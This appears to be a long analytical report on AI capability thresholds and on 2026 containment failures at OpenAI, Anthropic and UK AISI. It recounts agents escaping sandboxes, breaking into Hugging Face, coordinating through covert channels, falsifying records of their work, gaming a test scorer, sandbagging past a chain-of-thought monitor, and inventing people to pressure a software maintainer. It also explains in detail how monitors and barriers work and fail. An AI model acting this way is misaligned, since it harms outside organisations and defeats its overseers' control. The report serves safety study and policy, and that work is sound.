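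Google's closest equivalent is a Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including for high-risk internal uses.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the safeguards anyway because it expected that future models might soon need them.

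Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the CBRN threshold. It had not determined that the model had passed, but its policy required the same protections in either case. The company ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3 and reserved the right to relax the new protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

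Anthropic deliberately limited its misuse safeguards to stopping people from getting extended help with a weapons project, rather than single facts that anyone could look up. It especially wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's refusals that work across many forbidden requests. Separate programs called classifiers read users' messages and the model's answers, and blocked a small class of dangerous material as it appeared. The company also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and retrained the classifiers on synthetic examples of the ones it found.

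Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. For example, it required two people to approve access and began limiting the rate of outgoing data. To set these limits, staff had to find out what data was already flowing out, which also made intrusions easier to detect.

These precautions were manageable, though the classifiers required moderately more computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Nine months later, Anthropic judged that the burden of introducing ASL-3 unilaterally had been reasonable, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels.

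### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a more expensive decision in 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them, without human intervention.
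2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" means the owners have added protections against attack. OpenAI based its warning on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and it tightened security without waiting for a firm result. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, added encryption for the weights, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

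OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran the first two tests in the table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and using flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
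| CyScenarioBench: long attack tasks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Sandbox Bench is the test most directly relevant to containment. OpenAI says its security does not depend on the kinds of software in this test, because further layers surround them. But Astra broke this first layer nearly half the time, while the previous model almost never could.

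Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

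The expert tests matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, including an escape from the browser's sandbox. The specialists then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

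Irregular's findings were less clear-cut. Astra's successes in Irregular's tests included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short. It chose the more cautious reading, which seems right given how little time and human help the attacks needed.

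### What the Critical threshold required

OpenAI had not decided in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its framework said only that the company would halt further development until it had specified them. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this gap. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the revision was still a plan when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had to write its new security requirements when the model that needed them already existed.

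Some of the safeguards are meant to stop malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also check conversations, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting without permission, including inside the company. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code written by a model, and networks designed so that a single breach does not give access to the internet. Automated monitors examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. If they report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring adds roughly 20%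 to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would try to misbehave. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that passing such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what its chain of thought reveals, which weakens one of the safeguards the threshold brought in.

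### The zone of ambiguity

For both Opus 4 and Astra, the company acted before it knew whether the model had passed the capability threshold. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer. In February 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but nobody can tell whether the model has passed it.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models can pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. They don't show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work correctly may still be unable to guide a novice through it. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end, and a finding that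 the older model was safe would be little evidence that the newer ones are.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty. Astra scored above the company's pass marks on three of four tests for High biological ability, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and acknowledges that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. For the Critical biological threshold, it uses one older test and three new ones, and Astra passed none. OpenAI acknowledges that pass marks for the new tests are difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, among other evidence. Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than a demonstration of the dangerous ability, because the pass marks are provisional and the tasks are only related to that ability.

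### Why tests can understate ability

A model may score low on a capability test only because it refused to answer some questions. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about the practical side of biological work, below the 80% pass mark. It refused 16 of the questions, and counting those refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because someone who got around the refusals might get the answers. Developers can also test a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required.

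Testing may also understate what later users can get a model to do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, since people keep finding better tools and instructions for existing models. UK AISI's tests with a higher token limit showed how large the difference can be. Google allows for this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model could reach a Critical level between two full assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the Critical level, Google may move the alert threshold.

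Google thinks this problem is smaller for AI research. Outsiders might try harder than Google to get a model to help with dangerous biology, but Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI development than it does. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside formal tests.

A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to sandbag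 covertly.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability, as happened when Astra remembered a browser flaw. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test software. Developers can't correct for both kinds of error by lowering every pass mark, because they don't know which is larger in a given test.

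### Whether to act without proof

The main argument for adding safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out is that failing to protect a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than protecting a harmless one. The first could cause irreversible harm, while the second wastes money and annoys some users. If extra safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, they are worth having on expected cost alone when the chance of that loss is more than one in 1,000. A few weeks of testing can hardly rule out a chance that small.

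Requiring developers to show that a model is below the threshold also gives them a reason to test it well, since stronger safeguards apply if the tests are too weak to show this. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a company could avoid the expense by running weak tests. Acting early also gives staff practice. Anthropic said that applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 let it develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them.

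Critics can reply that this makes the threshold a matter of judgement. No test rules out a dangerous ability completely, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and that person usually works for the developer. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group uses "holistic judgment" to make a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, though a board committee oversees their decisions. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

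The cost comparison doesn't settle whether stronger protection is needed, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any precaution. As safeguards become more expensive, a company also has more to gain from judging that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic could err on the side of safety with Opus 4 when that meant classifiers and bandwidth limits. If the next level requires protection against states, the company could lose its place in the market by being equally cautious, and its staff may become more willing to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

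Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act. But it found that its uncertainty, though enough to justify precautions inside the company, made "a weak external case" for shared measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports Anthropic now publishes but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

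These objections are better reasons to constrain the developer's judgement than to wait for proof, which may come only after someone has misused the model or it has escaped. A developer could state before testing which results would show that a model had not reached a threshold, and let an outside group run some of the tests. OpenAI did part of this with Astra. It set pass marks for its biology tests in advance, and it published Irregular's failure to find a successful attack on fully hardened targets, although that result counted against OpenAI's conclusion.

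## How containment failures have changed the rules

A capability threshold lets a developer tighten its rules before anything goes wrong, but several of the largest changes in 2026 came after AI agents had exceeded the limits of a test. Revising a rule after an incident involves detecting the problem, stopping the activity, investigating, changing the requirement and then resuming work. An organisation that resumes too early may fix only the part of the failure it has noticed, as OpenAI did in early July.

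### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could use some shared internal services. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
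|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training despite the restrictions | An internal team noticed at about that time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Staff traced an alert to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing |
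| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI detected the July escape 11 days after it began and 54 days after agents first reached the internet in May. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

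Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI agreed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. Part of the problem was communication between staff. In May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand how significant this was.

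OpenAI eventually responded much more strongly. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation, required stronger sandboxes in that research environment and at first cut off all outgoing network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model behind most of the activity.

### What the outside review added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

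The review also found that the agents seemed less interested in the answers than in how the test's scoring program worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found a way to produce the required answer anyway, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack, but removing impossible tasks, or training agents to stop when they meet one, might have.

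OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company's response and planned repairs were also outside its scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also acknowledged that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

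METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then examine why a model acted as it did and whether the developer could have known earlier.

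### OpenAI's August requirements

OpenAI announced new requirements for its research systems on 18 August and gave more detail in its technical report. It was still implementing some of them at the time.

| Area | Before the incident | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Workload isolation | A separate container for each run | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network isolation | No direct internet access for some tests, but indirect routes through shared services | Two independent layers of control, so that one breach does not open a way out |
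| Security testing | Existing checks and red-teaming | Regular automated attacks on the barriers, becoming continuous |
| Monitoring | Many large training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to a serious alert | On-call staff decided whether to stop | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

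The monitoring works in stages to limit the computing it needs. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that all the stages together use roughly 20% extra computing, but the amount varies widely between workloads.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff must now stop a test if doubt remains. In June they let one continue because they did not think they had to stop it. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. At the rate seen in the July incident, agents could exchange about 570 messages in that time. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

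OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This supports the wider coverage, but the test favoured the monitors because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the ones in its review better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They may do worse with unfamiliar behaviour.

### Anthropic's wrongly connected tests

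On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The partner had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the internet.

Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, which went unnoticed from January until August, when staff discovered it while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

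Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. It announced improvements to its containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. It also found that the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

A wider review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It covered less serious cases in which Claude had misused real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, some of which had used it as a normal part of the test.

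### The UK institute's own incident

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, and attackers can use the internet. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

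In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

A general security monitor detected unusual traffic on 28 July, after the activity had continued for up to three days. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The rules of the test allowed internet access, so no agent had escaped from its sandbox. UK AISI had accepted the risk of allowing internet access with earlier models and wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

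UK AISI halted its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. Monitors would watch tests live and could block actions. Designers would assume that a capable model might go beyond its task, and would check that each task could be solved by the intended route. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

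UK AISI's response was the most orderly of the three. It stopped quickly, published its findings on 4 August and set conditions for resuming, although the halt suspended its riskiest tests for about two months.

### Configuration errors or an outdated standard

Some commentators see these incidents as ordinary mistakes. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blames flaws in the evaluations, not rogue models. Anthropic's cases fit this view well, since someone could have checked that a supposedly offline test was offline. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login details, and in July its agents exploited a flaw that was already public. UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test. Standard security practice already covered most of these failures.

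Others think that capable agents have made ordinary mistakes much more dangerous, and that the level of error organisations used to tolerate was itself an outdated standard. OpenAI now warns that agents may find and exploit a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfect environment. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly concludes that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

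OpenAI's experience in early July is strong evidence for the second view. The company found a serious compromise, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. They also used several zero-days, which checking the settings would not have revealed.

The UK figures allow a rough comparison between models in the same kind of test. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. The permissive setup alone was not enough to cause the behaviour. But the difference between models may reflect their tendency to break the rules as well as their skill, and faulty instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs.

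Removing errors from an environment may not be enough to contain newer models if they are better at finding the errors that remain. Suppose an environment contains ten errors that could each let an agent out, and an older model has a 1% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is about 10%. If staff remove eight of the errors but a newer model has a 90% chance of finding each of the other two, the chance rises to 99%.

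The second view therefore explains more of the evidence, although the repairs that follow from the first are cheap and overdue. Better checklists and training would address carelessness, but if agents will find whatever the checklist misses, an organisation also needs barriers that still hold when one part fails. Such barriers are now part of OpenAI's network requirement.

Better-behaved models would help too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think stronger security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI found that, in this test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But if one agent in 20 would otherwise attack, a 100-fold reduction still leaves about five attackers among 10,000 agents. UK AISI holds that good containment should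 not depend on whether the model respects its limits.

### When the first failure might be severe

Learning from incidents works only if people survive the early ones with enough time and control to change the rules. As an invented example, suppose developers need 20 incidents to discover the main weaknesses in their containment, and each has an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 18%. If more capable models raise the risk to 10% per incident, that chance rises to about 88%. A method that works for small failures can therefore become unacceptable as the possible damage grows.

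People also have to notice the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its January failure until August, and only because it was preparing material for someone else. A more capable agent might hide its actions better. The agents in the OpenAI incident studied how to falsify the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsification was all small in scale, but investigators can't assume that the records of a future incident will be complete.

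People who study an incident mainly learn about the failure that occurred, even when they understand it well. After July, developers know to look for agents that communicate through shared services, but they know less about routes that no agent has yet used.

Developers can learn some of the same lessons from minor violations, with less harm, if they treat them as seriously as breaches. OpenAI is writing rules that would require staff to escalate attempts to get around a barrier and unauthorised coordination between agents, even if no harm followed. If such rules had applied in May, the company would have had more than six weeks to act before agents reached Hugging Face.

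One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether that is right, but a developer that waits for another incident before strengthening its containment is relying on that incident being mild.

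## Containment that depends less on the attacker's skill

If a barrier works only until an agent finds a flaw in it, developers have to keep repairing it as models improve. Removing the agent's route to the outside gives more lasting protection, because a program can't send data over a missing cable, however skilled it is.

Ordinary virtual machines already look too weak to contain the best models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August blog post from the security company Trail of Bits about OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. After seeing how the model succeeded, and how often, the post's author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Too much of the software is open to attack, and even a harmless feature such as a display gives an agent more to attack.

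Developers can reduce the exposed part but rarely eliminate it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products using 14 operating-system functions linked to earlier attacks. Code inside the sandbox could still reach between 5 and 12 of them, depending on the product. A reachable function isn't necessarily exploitable, but each one gives an agent another place to look for a flaw.

Four other measures rely less on flaws staying hidden. A developer can disconnect the system, limit how fast data leaves, use separate hardware with one-way links, or run software whose isolation has been mathematically proven.

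### Removing the connection

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now search and browse a large collection of web pages that OpenAI stored and indexed beforehand. OpenAI cited the current limits of monitoring, internet security and alignment research (IANS, 2026, *Rogue AI threat*). In September, a model in training had reached the internet again because of a configuration error.

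As long as the isolation holds, nothing a model does to a stored copy of a web page can change the real website. A fixed copy also makes it easier for researchers to repeat a run exactly, which Babcock and colleagues wanted from a container in 2016.

OpenAI could not simply drop web tasks from training, because models need to practise finding information, operating websites and using software. Without that practice, their training would no longer resemble the work they do later. A stored copy of the web is only a partial substitute because it goes out of date, and someone has to simulate any site that responds to its users.

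In August OpenAI said its stricter security requirements had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, but then had to review each workload separately.

The offline environment is not an air gap. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. A week earlier, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them. He was not sure that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting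 alone. OpenAI avoided much of the burden by disconnecting the models rather than the whole data centre, but it still needs software to keep the models away from the remaining connections.

Exceptions can undo this kind of isolation. Before the July incident, OpenAI had already disabled internet access for some tasks, but it let models install software packages through a shared service, which gave the agents an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to Kitson, some escaped from their microVMs. OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects and says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security, but it acknowledges that stronger models may find new weaknesses. The security of a software-enforced offline policy therefore still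 depends partly on the attacker's skill.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

If the rate of outgoing data is capped, stealing a file takes at least as long as the file's size divided by that rate. A one-terabyte file would take at least 11.6 days at one megabyte per second, or 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day.

A thief with access to the weights can shorten this by compressing them first. Lossless compression keeps every number exact but saves fairly little space, assumed to be 30% in the table. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters of the space. This usually lowers quality somewhat, but the result may still be good enough to use.

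| Stolen material | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 100 days |
| Weights after 30% lossless compression | 700 gigabytes | 8.1 days | 70 days |
| Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 25 days |
| Ten pages of research notes | 30 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second |

Rate limits do almost nothing to protect the research notes, so developers have to restrict who has the know-how, as RAND's insight security levels do.

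Even for weights, the limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the developer notices. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape. In that time, a limit of one megabyte per second would let out 950 gigabytes, which is 95% of the complete weights and far more than the rounded copy. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would let out 11% of the complete weights or 44% of the rounded copy. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, long enough for a thief to take the full terabyte even at the slower rate.

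A developer can calculate the limit from these figures by dividing the size of the smallest useful copy by the longest time a theft might go unnoticed. For a 250-gigabyte copy and 30 days, the limit would have to be below about 8.3 gigabytes a day. The limit also has to apply to all exits combined. If ten sites each allowed 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used them all could collect a terabyte in ten days.

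Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. They apply to the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block a transfer when they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being noticed.

Such limits interfere little with a small text service. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 billion tokens of output. A service that has hundreds of millions of users or produces video may need much more, and every increase also helps a thief. If the limit is a software setting on an ordinary computer, an intruder who takes over that computer can change it, which is a good reason for RAND to ask for hardware limits at SL4.

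### Separate hardware and one-way links

Two virtual machines on one computer share a processor, so one can signal the other by varying the machine's speed, a covert channel that Lampson described. In OpenAI's tests, agents on supposedly isolated machines used shared hardware to exchange messages. When OpenAI began monitoring that channel, the agents switched to shared storage.

Giving each agent its own computer removes the channel through the shared processor, however clever the agent is. The agents must also share no storage or network service, or they can communicate through those instead. Separate computers are expensive because one agent can't use a processor that another has left idle, and a developer running thousands of agents might be able to afford them only for its riskiest tests.

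A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. The receiving end has no hardware to send light back, so even an attacker who controls the software at both ends cannot reverse the flow.

The direction of a one-way link determines what it protects. An inward link could deliver stored web pages to a training environment and let nothing out, which would protect the weights. An outward link could carry monitoring records to staff while preventing anyone outside from sending commands in. Power stations use outward links for a similar purpose.

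Data sent in the permitted direction can still do harm. Web pages that enter through an inward link may contain malicious instructions, and an agent could hide a message in the records that leave through an outward link. The sender also gets no confirmation that data arrived, so engineers have to add error correction or send everything more than once. Installing one link in each direction between the same two networks restores two-way communication, and safety again depends on what checks the traffic. A model that answers customers needs both directions, so diodes suit training and testing better than a public service.

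Separate hardware doesn't remove every physical route either. Researchers have sent data slowly across air gaps using sound, heat and stray radio signals. These methods usually need a receiver nearby, so they are a greater concern when an insider helps the attacker.

### Software with a proof of isolation

Engineers can try to prove that a kernel behaves correctly, instead of testing it and hoping that no flaws remain. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine). A research team in Australia completed the main proof of seL4 in 2009.

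The proof shows that seL4's C code does what its specification states for every possible input. This rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of an area of memory. Later proofs showed that seL4 can enforce isolation, which means that a program cannot read or change data without the right to do so. For some processors, another proof shows that the machine code matches the C code.

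An ordinary operating system can run inside one compartment on seL4. An agent might take over that whole operating system and still be unable to reach the next compartment, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

seL4's proofs rest on demanding assumptions. The hardware has to behave as the proofs assume, and in 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in most modern processors that let programs read data they had no right to see, so this assumption can fail. The start-up code and some short hand-written sections have to be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory need separate restrictions. Someone also has to set the access rights properly, because seL4 will enforce a policy even if it gives an agent too much access. The proof that data cannot leak does not cover timing, so it doesn't rule out messages sent through small changes in a machine's speed.

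Such proofs have covered only small programs because they take so much work. The 2009 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover roughly 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same rate, a program of one million lines would need 23 million lines of proof and about 2,300 person-years.

AI could make larger proofs practical by writing them. A relatively small program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the author, and even a model that its developer suspects would try to escape could write the proof. People would still have to check the specification, which states what the proof must show. Otherwise, the model could produce a valid proof of something useless, such as that no data leaves through a port the machine doesn't have.

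### Green's doubts about sandboxing

These measures control where data can go, but an agent can also do harm through a channel it is allowed to use. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 30 September 2026) examines this problem after the summer's incidents. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

Green harshly criticizes OpenAI's maintenance, including its failure in July to fix a flaw that had been public for weeks. Better maintenance would have removed that flaw, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a carefully maintained sandbox would have performed.

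Green's argument about communication between agents is harder to answer with better maintenance. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Different people's personal assistants could pass on instructions in the same way through email, chat or shared documents. Green thinks these are the ingredients of a worm, which is malicious software that spreads itself between systems. OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, though Green says nobody has yet seen such an attack outside research.

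Such a worm could spread without any agent escaping. Each agent could stay inside a flawless virtual machine and send only messages that its owner allows. Even a kernel with proven isolation would deliver those messages, because the access rights permit them.

Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one. The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov shows why this is difficult. They measured six properties but chose not to combine them into one score because operators have different needs. A microVM left the most attack-related functions reachable, although buyers might expect that type of product to isolate best. Better measurements would help buyers choose a sandbox but would not stop Green's worm.

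CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, comes closer to addressing his concern by separating access from authority. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and a second control has to limit what the agent may do there. In CoSAI's example, a gym's booking agent had limits on which service it could call but not on whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants developers to tie each action to a particular person, resource and condition. An agent that delegates work to another should be able to pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more.

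Such permissions would limit the damage from a malicious instruction, since the agent that received it could act only within its own task. They would not stop the instruction from spreading if the task included sending messages. OpenAI's October changes include new systems to detect covert channels between agents, but the changes apply to training and internal evaluation. Sandboxing may therefore be enough for a system that can work alone, but Green's doubts seem justified for agents that exchange messages with people and other agents.

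### The cost in usefulness

Disconnecting a system completely would remove most of these risks, but it would also prevent the system from doing useful work. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that nearly all the benefit of model weights comes from using them online, so customers' requests have to reach the computers that hold them.

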